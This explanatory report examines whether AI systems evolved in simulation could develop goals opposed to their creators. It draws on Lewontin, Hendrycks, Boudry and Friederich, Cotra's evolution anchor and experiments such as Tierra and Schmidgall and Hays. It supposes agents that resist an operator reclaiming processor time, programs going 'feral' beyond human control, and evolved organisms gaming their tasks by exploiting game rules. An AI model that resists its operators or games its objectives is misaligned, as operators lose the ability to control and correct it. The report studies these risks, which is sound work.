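# Whether an AI system that evolves in simulation could develop goals opposed to its creators

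## The argument and the ideas it depends on

Simulated evolution repeatedly copies, varies and selects programs or simulated creatures inside a computer. Engineers use it to find designs that nobody has worked out by hand. Researchers in artificial life, the study of man-made systems that behave in some ways like living ones, use it to learn about evolution itself, because a computer can run thousands of generations in the time an animal takes to raise one. Some writers argue that this process could produce capable systems whose goals conflict with their creators' interests. Others reply that this would happen only if people chose to create the conditions for it.

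### One cycle of copying, mutation and selection

In a hypothetical experiment, called the example run in this report, 10,000 small programs, or agents, share a computer with a fixed amount of processor time. Each agent is a self-replicator, a program that makes copies of itself, so how common it becomes depends on its own copying. The computer gives every agent an equal slice of time in turn. Memory has room for only 10,000 agents, so each new copy overwrites an existing agent at random.

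An agent uses its slices of time to copy its own instructions, one by one, to another place in memory. Occasionally an instruction changes during copying, which is called a mutation. Most mutations break the program, and a broken agent leaves no copies before another agent's offspring overwrites it. Many others make no difference. A few help, for instance by removing a redundant instruction so that the agent finishes each copy a little sooner. Its descendants inherit the shorter code, so they also copy themselves faster and take up more of the 10,000 places. The next cycle starts from this changed population.

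Fitness here means how many surviving copies a variant leaves compared with its rivals. Small differences in fitness compound quickly. If a variant leaves 1.1 copies each round for every one its rivals leave, the ratio of its numbers to theirs grows by a factor of 1.1 per round. Starting as one agent in 10,000, it makes up half the population after about 97 rounds (ln 9,999 ÷ ln 1.1). With an advantage of 1 per cent, this takes about 926 rounds, which is under sixteen hours if a round takes a minute. Most such variants die out by chance while they are still rare, so this calculation applies only to those that survive the first few rounds.

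Running ten thousand agents at once is no longer far-fetched. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it ran roughly that many on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Those agents did not replicate themselves, however, and OpenAI's run resembles the example run only in the number of agents.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, condensed Darwin's theory into three conditions:

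- **Variation:** individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Differential fitness:** different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- **Heredity:** parents and offspring resemble one another in how much they contribute to later generations.

Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve while all three conditions hold. The example run meets them because mutation makes agents differ, some agents copy themselves faster than others, and the copies inherit that speed. The conditions don't require genes or living tissue. Lewontin himself applied them to bare RNA molecules, which Spiegelman and his colleagues had evolved in a test tube with a copying enzyme. With an inhibitor present, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0, so over 41 minutes the ratio of mutants to originals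 would grow about 1,450-fold. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage.

Natural selection also does not require scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster still increases its share. Selection would therefore occur in the example run even without the cap on processor time and memory. The cap ensures that the slower copiers disappear, whereas in unlimited space they would only become a smaller fraction of a growing population.

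Philosophers have since found gaps in the conditions, and the article *Natural Selection* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several. Two variants may leave the same average number of offspring and differ only in how long a generation takes. The faster one still spreads, even though the condition of differential fitness fails if fitness is strictly a count of offspring. This is the ordinary case for self-replicating programs, so fitness in the example run has to count copies over a period of time, not copies per agent. Other populations meet all three conditions but do not change, because selection holds several variants in balance. A designer whose system meets Lewontin's conditions therefore knows that selection can act, but not that it will produce anything impressive.

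### Who decides what reproduces

Lewontin's conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting. In most engineering uses of simulated evolution, people write a fitness measure, which is a formula for scoring each program. A separate routine, not the programs themselves, does the copying. It runs and scores each candidate, copies the high scorers with small changes and deletes the rest. If the score is the distance a simulated robot walks in a minute, designs that walk far multiply. The engineers can change which designs multiply by rewriting the fitness measure.

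The example run has no scoring function. An agent's fitness is just the number of surviving copies that result from what it does. An operator who wants the agents to sort lists of numbers can only encourage this by changing the simulated world so that agents get processor time for sorting.

Breeding is selection in which people decide what reproduces, either by picking the parents by eye or by writing a fitness measure that picks them. In open selection, no person decides what reproduces. *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin, 1990) describes an early computer example of each. The breeding example is Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", branching line drawings whose shape depends on a few abstract genes. The computer produces offspring with random mutations, a person chooses the ones that look pleasing, and only those breed. Within a few steps, the drawings come to resemble many different organisms.

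The example of open selection is VENUS, a simulation by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues. It is based on Core Wars, a game in which programs compete for a computer's memory. In VENUS, programs can mutate, and every memory location receives "resources" at a steady rate. A program can run only where there are enough of them. When resources were plentiful, simple programs that copied themselves and split emerged from partly random starting conditions. Rasmussen's group set the supply of resources but did not choose which programs survived. People can therefore shape the conditions of open selection a good deal without deciding its result.

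Other writers make the same distinction under different names. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people impose the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, use the biological concept of domestication, which applies to a population if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, since most choose their own mates. Animals that regain control of their reproduction have gone feral, and a program would go feral in the same sense if it gained control of its own copying and so passed from breeding to open selection.

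Breeding can still be dangerous. People breed dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could select its AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copies.

### From Butler to artificial life

In June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand, raised this worry in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in The Press of Christchurch. He proposed that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection had shaped animals and plants, which makes his machines a case of breeding. He thought machines would one day rule the earth and keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. He expected them to be kind because they would depend on people for repair and reproduction. But he conceded that this dependence might not last, since people had every interest in building machines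 that could make more machines. He closed by calling for the destruction of every machine. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea, commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it.

In a talk to a Cambridge discussion club around 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall described how machines could evolve without people selecting them. He imagined a machine that makes others like itself, with slight accidental differences. The copies best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and last longest, and natural selection would then be "in full operation". In 1879, George Eliot wrote of a narrator who foresees machines that repair and reproduce themselves and displace humanity without being conscious of anything.

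In an essay published in a scientific volume in 1991, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin discussed computer viruses at length. These self-copying programs were already a public nuisance, but Farmer and Belin noted that they did not evolve unaided, because random changes to the code almost always destroyed it. They expected somebody eventually to create a virus with a robust capacity to evolve, which would progress "far beyond its initial form". Their gravest warning was that once self-reproducing war machines were in place, people might be unable to dismantle them even if everyone agreed to.

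Farmer and Belin expected control to pass gradually from people to artificial organisms. People would first edit the organisms' "genomes" for commercial purposes, and later the organisms, as they grew more intelligent, would edit their own. The essay also offers some hope, since it holds that the forces that create artificial life will shape it and that people will determine its innate drives at the outset. It therefore contains early versions of both sides of the present dispute. It lacked a program that evolved well after a mutation, but the biologist Thomas Ray had one in Tierra at about the same time. *Out of Control* recounts that a self-copying program of 80 bytes in Tierra gave rise overnight to one of 22 bytes.

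### The argument in five premises

In its modern form the argument runs as follows.

1. Evolution inside a computer can produce capable systems.
2. Selection favours whatever reproduces.
3. Selection leaves systems with goals whose pursuit served reproduction in the past.
4. Those goals can conflict with the interests of the systems' creators.
5. Nobody need intend this.

The conclusion is that simulated evolution could produce a capable system with opposed goals, meaning goals that lead it to damage its creators' interests or resist their decisions. This is only a claim about what could happen, so someone may accept all five premises and still think the outcome very unlikely.

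The premise that selection favours whatever reproduces is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't require the programs to want to reproduce. As Lo and Zhao put it, systems whose behaviour supports more replication simply become more common. The premise that selection will produce goals is much harder to establish, because selection preserves behaviour that works, and an agent can copy itself very well by following a fixed routine without having a goal. If a goal does evolve, it will probably be a proxy goal, something the system pursues because pursuing it led to reproduction in the past. Agents in the example run might come to seek processor time, for instance, because agents that obtained more of it left more copies. They could keep seeking it after an operator had switched copying off.

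Dan Hendrycks (2023) gives the fullest recent defence of the later premises in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that selfish behaviour in AI would not have to be designed, because it will appear where selection rewards it. He adds that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that AI systems might go through several generations within minutes. His example is a population of business agents with different restrictions. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the second brings in more profit and more companies adopt it.

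That example differs from simulated evolution because companies and armies do the selecting when they choose which AI systems to use. In the example run, agents copy themselves without any customer choosing them. Hendrycks's reasoning about competition may well apply there too, but his evidence about how firms behave does not, so anyone who applies his conclusion to an experiment with self-replicators needs separate grounds for it.

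### The reply: somebody has to build it

The counterargument is that an evolved system will have opposed goals only if people make deliberate design choices that lead to them, such as letting programs control their own copying or writing a fitness measure that rewards the wrong traits. Boudry and Friederich develop this case against Hendrycks. They argue that he uses Lewontin's definition of natural selection, which covers breeding as well as blind, unguided selection, while his alarming conclusions depend on what the unguided kind does. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders made many of them meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich compare present AI systems to dogs, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

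This reply does not dispute premise 1, since bred systems can be as capable as any others. It accepts premise 2 but makes it less worrying, because under breeding "whatever reproduces" means whatever the breeders choose. It denies that premises 3 and 4 hold in general, because a system that reproduces by pleasing people has been selected for pleasing people, and goals shaped by that selection need not conflict with people's goals. Its main objection is to premise 5, that nobody need intend the outcome.

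But a researcher who starts the example run intends open selection, since she wrote the copying rule, without necessarily intending or even foreseeing the goals that result. The counterargument's strong point, that somebody must set up the conditions, is therefore compatible with premise 5's strong point, that nobody needs to want the result. The remaining dispute is whether the conditions could also arise without anyone choosing them, through an escape or through many small decisions whose combined effect no one considers. Boudry and Friederich concede that if superintelligent systems went feral and competed for resources without human supervision, the danger to human societies could be grave. Boudry and the three defenders of *Evolvable AI* resumed the debate in PNAS in 2026. *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, by the blogger prior probability, compares their papers.

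### Harm, goals and hostility

Much of the disagreement is about words, because people use "conflict" to mean three things: behaviour that harms people, a goal that the system represents internally, and hostility.

A system can behave harmfully without having a goal. In the autumn of 1988, a self-copying program spread across the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, and by Farmer and Belin's account brought computing at many major universities and national laboratories to a standstill. The program used up machine time by copying itself, and the speed of that copying is enough to explain the damage.

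People can easily speak figuratively of such a program as wanting something. Boudry and Friederich observe that people say a chess program "wants" to win, and that one could equally say the genes of cocker spaniels use floppy ears to trick breeders into copying them. But the chess program has no conception of what it is or of how it acts on the world. Boudry and Friederich reserve "selfish" in the full sense for systems that do have such awareness and whose unconditional goals include their own continued existence. A system between these two could still have a real, though narrow, goal. For example, a fairly simple agent could represent a target, such as a certain amount of processor time, compare its present share with that target and choose actions to close the gap, while knowing nothing of the people who run the computer.

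Hostility is a still narrower category, in which a system pursues harm to people as a goal in itself. Selection in the example run would favour hostility only if hurting the operators gained a system more copies than it lost through the effort, and it is hard to see why it usually would. The argument does not depend on hostility either. Butler imagined machines that would be supreme but perpetually calm and free of evil passions. Hendrycks fears agents with "little regard for humans", which describes indifference.

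Suppose an operator in the example run tries to reclaim some processor time and an agent keeps it. If the agent represents that time as something to secure and acts to secure it, it has an opposed goal, even if it doesn't care about the operator. If the agent only runs a copying loop that never checks for a stop command, the operator loses the same processor time, but the agent has no goal and adding the check would solve the problem.

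## Could simulated evolution produce a system capable enough to matter?

The argument's first premise is that evolution inside a computer can produce capable systems. How capable they would have to be depends on the harm. The self-copying program of 1988 could do little except copy itself, yet it halted university computers, and the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects without having a brain. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's 2026 press release for *Evolvable AI*, uses the virus to argue that evolving AI could be dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. A system would need far more ability to get past competent operators who were trying to stop it. Most published estimates concern human-level intelligence, which is more than the argument requires.

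### What a year of generations amounts to

If each generation in the example run takes one minute, the run completes 525,600 generations in a year. At 25 years per generation, humans would need about 13 million years to complete that many, roughly twice the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

The comparison makes the computer look better than it should, because evolution also depends on population size. Ten thousand agents per generation over 525,600 generations make about 5.3 billion lives. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites an estimate that 10^19 insects are alive at any one time, which is about two billion insects for every agent the run produces in a year. Selection can spread a useful change only after a mutation has produced it. If a particular change turns up once in a trillion copies, the example run would take about 190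 years on average to produce it, while the insects would produce it about ten million times in a single generation.

A generation can take a minute only because the agents are so simple. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, a human brain has just under 10^11 neurons, and a very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per simulated second. If all 10,000 agents had brains of that size, and each needed ten years of experience before its abilities showed, simulating a generation in a minute would take about 5 × 10^24 operations per second. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is roughly 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second, about 1/3,500 of the required rate.

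The agents' world also limits what can evolve. If agents can leave more copies of themselves only by copying faster, half a million generations will produce only very fast copiers.

### The computation needed to repeat evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that, since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. In one version of this argument, they could do so by running evolution again on a fast enough computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast that computer would have to be.

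They left out most of the history of life, because a programmer does not have to reinvent the chemistry of cells, and counted only the last billion years, in which nervous systems appeared. They gave each of the 10^19 insects the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons alive at any time. The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail matters. A model that lumps many neurons together might need about one operation per neuron per second, while a very detailed one might need 10^10. To squeeze the billion years into one year of computing, they concluded, a machine would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. (Their stated inputs multiply out to about 10^34 at the low end, so the published minimum may be a thousand times too low.)

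Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation in her 2020 report on AI timelines, which compares the computation needed to train a transformative AI system with six biological quantities, or "anchors". By transformative she meant software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the passage in which she derives the evolution anchor. She took the average ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode worm, which she credited with 10^4 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second. She assumed 10^21 such animals alive at a time, and rounded a billion years to 10^16 seconds:

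10^4 FLOP per second × 10^21 animals × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra used this figure as a soft upper bound, assuming that human-designed methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, and gave it a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the objections to it. Several critics point out that the figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved. Sempere's own estimates of this missing computation are far too small to change the total, but simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, as one blogger proposed, would raise it to 10^60 FLOP.

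No one knows how detailed the world has to be, and Ahuja and Schmidt gave up trying to work out the least detailed world that would suffice. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Sempere's post thought that fairly simple games, played for an enormously long time, might be enough. Shulman and Bostrom likewise doubt that the best world for evolving intelligence is a copy of nature, since a designer could build one that rewards abstract reasoning instead of quick reflexes or sharp eyesight. If simulating the world took as much computation as simulating all the brains in it, Cotra's estimate of the total computation would only double.

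Another method starts from energy instead of neuron counts. Ege Erdil calculated that the energy Earth has received from the Sun could power 10^45 FLOP at the physical minimum of energy per operation. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that minimum with the efficiency of the human body, which gave 2 × 10^40 FLOP, and with that of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares the estimates with that run, converting Shulman and Bostrom's rates into one-year totals.

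| Estimate | Total FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end | 3 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^11 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, human-body efficiency | 2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^13 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Erdil, energy at the physical limit | 10^45 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^24 |

Cotra's figure is therefore about 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. Companies have probably trained larger models since. Vladimir Nesov, in the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the biggest models of 2026. Cotra's figure would still be nearly 80 trillion times that.

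Growth in computing will not close a gap of that size soon. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, training runs would reach 10^41 FLOP about twenty years after Grok 4. But the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and twenty more years of that would multiply spending by about 76 billion. If spending stayed flat and chip performance per dollar kept improving at its recent 49 per cent a year, reaching 10^41 FLOP would take about 83 years.

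These estimates assume that engineers would be as wasteful as evolution. Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence. Bigger brains use energy and delay maturity, so selection often worked against them, and much of the remaining selection drove contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have already proved lethal many times. Engineers could avoid much of this waste, for instance by selecting on a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom write that this might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and that they have no good way to tell which. The gap between Grok 4's training compute and Cotra's figure is about 14 orders of magnitude, in the middle of that range. A straightforward replay of evolution is therefore out of reach for the foreseeable future on these estimates,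 but it remains unclear whether an efficient shortcut exists.

### What our own existence shows

The estimates also assume that rerunning evolution would produce intelligence again. Its success on Earth doesn't show this, because any species that asks the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find an evolutionary history that led to intelligence, just as we do. If intelligence is anywhere near that hard to evolve, a faithful replay of the last billion years would almost certainly fail to produce it, and the computation needed for one success would exceed any figure in the table.

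Philosophers disagree about how far this undermines the inference. One school says that you should reason as if you were a random pick from all observers of your kind. On that view, our existence is almost no evidence of how common planets with intelligent life are, since all observers come from planets where evolution succeeded. Another school adds that your existence favours theories on which there are many observers. On that view, the theory that intelligence evolves easily gains a factor of 10^1000 over its rival, which outweighs any evidence from biology. But under the same principle, anyone who gives any credence to there being infinitely many observers like us must be certain that they exist, and many people take this as a reason to reject it.

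Without that principle, we have to look at what evolution did more than once. Octopuses, crows and elephants all developed memory, problem-solving and tool use in lineages separate from ours. The last ancestor we share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. We could have existed without octopuses becoming clever, so their intelligence is evidence that the path from worm to octopus is not absurdly hard.

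This evidence does not cover the origin of nervous systems or the step from tool use to human-level thought. Nervous systems evolved only once, by Shulman and Bostrom's account, and only the human lineage has taken the later step. An experimenter can skip the origin of neurons by starting with artificial neural networks, provided that their simplified neurons preserve whatever made real ones useful. The step to human-level thought remains unsupported. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by Erdil that selection effects of this kind could raise Cotra's anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10^47 FLOP.

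### Self-replicators in games and robot tasks

Small experiments show what evolution can do on an ordinary computer. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, put self-replicators into standard test environments for machine learning. Each "organism" was a neural network with 32 hidden neurons and occupied one cell in a row. At every time step, it had some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in a neighbouring cell if that cell was empty. Organisms received no score, but the program removed any that met the condition for death, so those that lived longer left more copies.

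In the simplest test, each organism had to push a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it, and died when the pole fell too far. The first 200 organisms in a row of 32 cells lasted about 100 time steps on average. Around the 225th organism, the average jumped to 1,500 steps, and shortly after the 300th, one appeared that never dropped the pole. Its descendants soon filled the row.

The Atari games gave odder results because organisms could survive without winning. In Pong, an organism died if its opponent scored. The population found a spot to leave its paddle where the opponent, which followed fixed rules, would always return the ball. In Space Invaders, the game ends when the last alien dies, so the organisms shot all but one and spent the rest of their lives dodging it. The boxers in one version stood in a corner and punched in a rhythm that made the computer opponent walk into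 the blows and back away without ever throwing a punch.

Schmidgall and Hays then gave the organisms a metabolism. In BattleZone, a tank game, they had to destroy enemy vehicles regularly to avoid starving. The resulting organism destroyed a median of 102 over its five lives, which is comparable with many of the best recorded scores, though several systems do better. A simulated two-legged walker proved harder. Its movements had a random element, so a good organism could die through bad luck, and the population repeatedly collapsed, occasionally to extinction. The population became stable when the researchers mutated only one in ten offspring and left the rest as exact copies.

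These results are impressive for how little computation they used. The quickest run took about a minute on one ordinary processor core and the slowest about a day. If the core performed 10^10 operations per second, the longest run used about 10^15 FLOP, which is 26 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's figure. The runs produced correspondingly narrow systems, each a small network that could do one task in one fixed body.

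The lack of a score also matters less than the paper suggests, because people decided what killed and fed the organisms, and changed those rules when they disliked the outcome. A robot arm that had to touch a series of targets learned to whirl round and sweep through every possible target, until the researchers made moving use up energy. No person picked the survivors, so this is open selection, but the worlds were so small that the researchers could still steer it closely. They had also built in the copying mechanism, so the organisms could not evolve better ways to copy themselves.

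### Why runs stop producing anything new

Evolution stalled in the balancing test, as is typical in artificial life. Organisms that never died filled all 32 cells, leaving no empty cells to copy into, so reproduction and evolution stopped. More often, copying continues but the population changes very little. Researchers call the missing property open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new kinds of things.

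Evolution in a simulation can stall because it has already found the improvements that its world rewards. Tierra's programs soon became much shorter, but a program that copies itself can't keep shrinking for long. On Earth, animals are a large part of one another's surroundings, so a faster predator creates a new problem for its prey, and any defence the prey evolves creates a new problem for the predator. Programs that share memory can also create some problems for one another, and Tierra produced tens of thousands of distinct programs from one ancestor. But if memory or processor time is the only thing worth taking, there are a limited number of ways to compete for it.

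Other runs stop improving even though better designs exist. An improvement may need five changes that are useless or harmful until all five are in place, and a population of 10,000 will rarely produce all five together. The program's structure may also rule an improvement out. Schmidgall and Hays's networks kept 32 hidden neurons throughout, so selection could not have added more. Longer runs do not remove any of these limits. A designer would have to supply harder problems, let the agents' structure grow, or find a better source of variation than random copying errors.

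### Starting from trained models

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, evolves programs by using language models to write the mutations. The user supplies a working program and code that scores the fitness of any version of it. The language model reads some of the better versions so far and suggests an edit. The computer runs and scores the result, and good versions go into a pool that is used to build later prompts. Among other results, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, from 1969, takes 49.

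This is breeding, since people write the fitness measure. The language model stays the same while the programs it edits improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, another 2025 system, coding agents edit their own code. In both systems, evolution adds something useful to a capable model on tasks that a computer can score, but neither is evidence that evolution makes the underlying model more intelligent in general.

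The argument about opposed goals does not depend on evolution producing a capable system, because the population can be capable from the start. Suppose each agent in the example run were a copy of a language model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for every token, or word-fragment, it produces. Each token would then take about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If each agent produced 50 tokens a second, 10,000 agents would use about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train Grok 4. A large company could afford that today, whereas replaying animal evolution would take trillions of times more computation than such a company could afford.

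This run would be cheaper if all the agents shared one set of parameters and differed only in their instructions, notes and tools. If the parameters varied too, each agent would need its own copy of about 100 gigabytes. The population would then fill a petabyte of fast memory, the equivalent of more than 12,000 H100 chips, which is expensive but not out of the question.

Developments since Cotra's report support this reading. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander judges that the report was right about much of the AI boom, but that its headline forecast of the 2050s no longer looks plausible, since most discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Developers built capable systems with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation by training them on human writing instead of evolving them from worms. This is not evidence that simulated evolution is efficient, but it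 means that the first premise can now hold in practice without evolution supplying the capability.

### Random, inherited and designed changes

According to the press release for *Evolvable AI*, AI could evolve faster than organisms because it could pass on what it learned during its life and improve itself by design instead of relying on lucky mutations.

Designed changes are better on average, but a language model takes far more computation to write one than a random copying error does. The cost of finding an improvement is roughly

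(cost of proposing a change + cost of testing it) ÷ chance that the change helps

As an illustration with invented odds, suppose that one random change in a million helps, compared with one in a hundred written by a language model, and that each written proposal takes 10^15 FLOP, or about 5,000 tokens from the model above. If a test takes 10^9 FLOP, as it might for a tiny program, an improvement takes 10^15 FLOP by random mutation and 10^17 by design, a hundred times more. If a test takes 10^18 FLOP, because each candidate has to work on a long task, an improvement takes 10^24 FLOP by random mutation and 10^20 by design, ten thousand times less. The two methods need equal compute when a test takes about 10^11 FLOP. Designed variation therefore helps most with complex systems, which are the ones that would cause concern. Even so, a ten-thousandfold reduction covers only four of the 14 orders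 of magnitude between Grok 4 and Cotra's figure, so it would not make it feasible to evolve intelligence from nothing.

Inherited learning saves work in another way. Suppose an agent can discover one useful trick during its one-minute life. If it can't pass the trick on, its offspring have to discover it again, and no agent ever knows more than one. If parents pass on what they learned, a lineage could accumulate up to 1,440 tricks in a day. It would also accumulate mistakes, and habits that made sense only in the situation where an ancestor learned them.

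Lineages can also take code from one another, much as bacteria exchange genes. Suppose ten changes arise in ten different agents in the example run, and each gives a 1 per cent advantage. If the lineages can't share code, they compete and most of the changes disappear. If each change had to reach half the population before the next one arose, all ten would take about 9,260 rounds. If one agent could copy the other nine changes and the advantages multiplied, it would have an advantage of about 10.5 per cent, and its descendants would make up half the population after about 93 rounds. Copied code won't always work in a new agent, though. And once agents accept code from unrelated agents, selection can favour code that spreads like a computer virus, merely because it is good at getting accepted.

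None of these shortcuts speeds up the test itself. Agents selected for the profit they earn over a month go through twelve generations a year, even if they design their offspring cleverly. Rapid evolution is therefore most likely where a computer can judge success in seconds, as in mathematics, programming and breaking into other computers.

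## What evolving programs have done in experiments

The argument's second premise, that selection favours whatever reproduces, is nearly true by definition, so no experiment is likely to refute it. But experiments show which traits reproduce well in practice, and the results have often surprised the people who ran them. These surprises matter to the dispute because an operator can rule out in advance only the traits she has thought of.

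### Parasites in Tierra

Thomas Ray built Tierra in 1990 and started each run with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. The set-up in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) resembles the example run, with memory for about 60,000 instructions and a separate simulated processor for each program. Once memory was 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that made the most errors. Ray also made copying slightly unreliable, so that about one bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

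A Tierra program labels places in its own code with short patterns. To reproduce, the ancestor searched for the labels at its beginning and end and subtracted one address from the other to get its length. It then reserved a block of memory of that length and called its copying routine, which copied the instructions into the block one at a time. A "divide" instruction then gave the copy its own processor. The first copy took 839 steps.

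A single flipped bit could change the label on the copying routine into the label marking the program's end. A program with this mutation measured its own length as 45 and copied only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring had no copying routine. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs read and run one another's code, though not overwrite one another's memory. When the short program searched for the label of a copying routine, it found one in a neighbour, and its processor ran that routine to copy the short program. Ray called these programs parasites. They usually appeared within the first few million steps of a run, and they spread because they had only 45 instructions to copy, while their hosts had 80.

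Parasites hurt their hosts only by taking up space, not by damaging their code. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, and they accumulated errors until the reaper deleted them. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

Hosts that resisted parasites soon evolved. A parasite could live alongside the ancestor indefinitely, but it died out when Ray put it between two programs of a certain 79-instruction type. A 51-instruction parasite later evolved that could get round this resistance. Programs that Ray called hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite's processor ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.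 This drove the parasites to extinction. Among the survivors, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. They were followed by 27-instruction cheats, which sat between two of these programs and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that all this took about a billion steps, or some 17 hours on the larger machines he used for long runs.

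Ray had predicted none of these relationships. He told Messenger, the University of Delaware's magazine, that he'd had "no idea" Tierra would produce so many types. The parasites also show that "whatever reproduces" can include programs that have lost the ability to copy themselves. Selection favoured them because only the number of copies mattered, not which program's code had produced them.

Ray could make programs evolve to be longer or shorter, but he did not choose what they did to one another. Equal slices of time favoured short programs. When he gave longer programs more time, programs grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions.

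Two of Ray's smaller results may be useful to anyone planning such a run. In one experiment, he put together 20 self-replicating types of different sizes with mutation switched off, and only eight were left after 30 million steps. When he repeated the experiment with one parasite added, 16 types, including the parasite, were left after 35 million steps. Exploitation can therefore keep a population diverse. Ray also saw two populations die out shortly after the typical length of their programs rose from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. At his error rates, an 80-instruction program miscopies itself in only 3 to 8 per cent of attempts, but a 1,000-instruction program makes between 0.4 and 1 error per copy on average. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the programs grew, and he thinks that hardly any could still copy themselves accurately.

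### Self-replicators from random code

Ray wrote the first self-replicator himself, but in *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) left its appearance to chance. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their language had ten instructions, which could move two pointers, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and loop. All other byte values did nothing when executed.

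In each round, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair into a string of 128 bytes and ran it. Then it split the string in half and returned both halves to the population. Since the instructions could write anywhere on the joined string, either program could change itself or its partner. The researchers didn't score the programs, and they never added or removed any. A self-replicator here is a program that overwrites its partner with a copy of itself.

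Self-replicators took over the memory within about 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the contents of the memory, because thousands of copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. To check whether the first self-replicators had been present from the start, they stopped the runs after 128 rounds and found takeovers in only three of 1,000. When they planted a handwritten self-replicator, it took over within 128 rounds in 22 per cent of runs, so many self-replicators must disappear before they can spread. Takeovers did not need random mutation, since they occurred in about half the runs with mutation switched off and a fixed pattern of pairings.

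Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a team that includes two of the original researchers, weakens that conclusion. The team wrote a detector that recognises a self-replicator before it has spread. The detector runs a program next to random bytes, takes the copy, and runs that next to new random bytes. After five generations, it checks whether most of the program has survived. The team then used a variant of the same language to compare interacting programs with plain guessing.

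| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Pairs of programs running together | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the running programs wrote | 1,700,000 |
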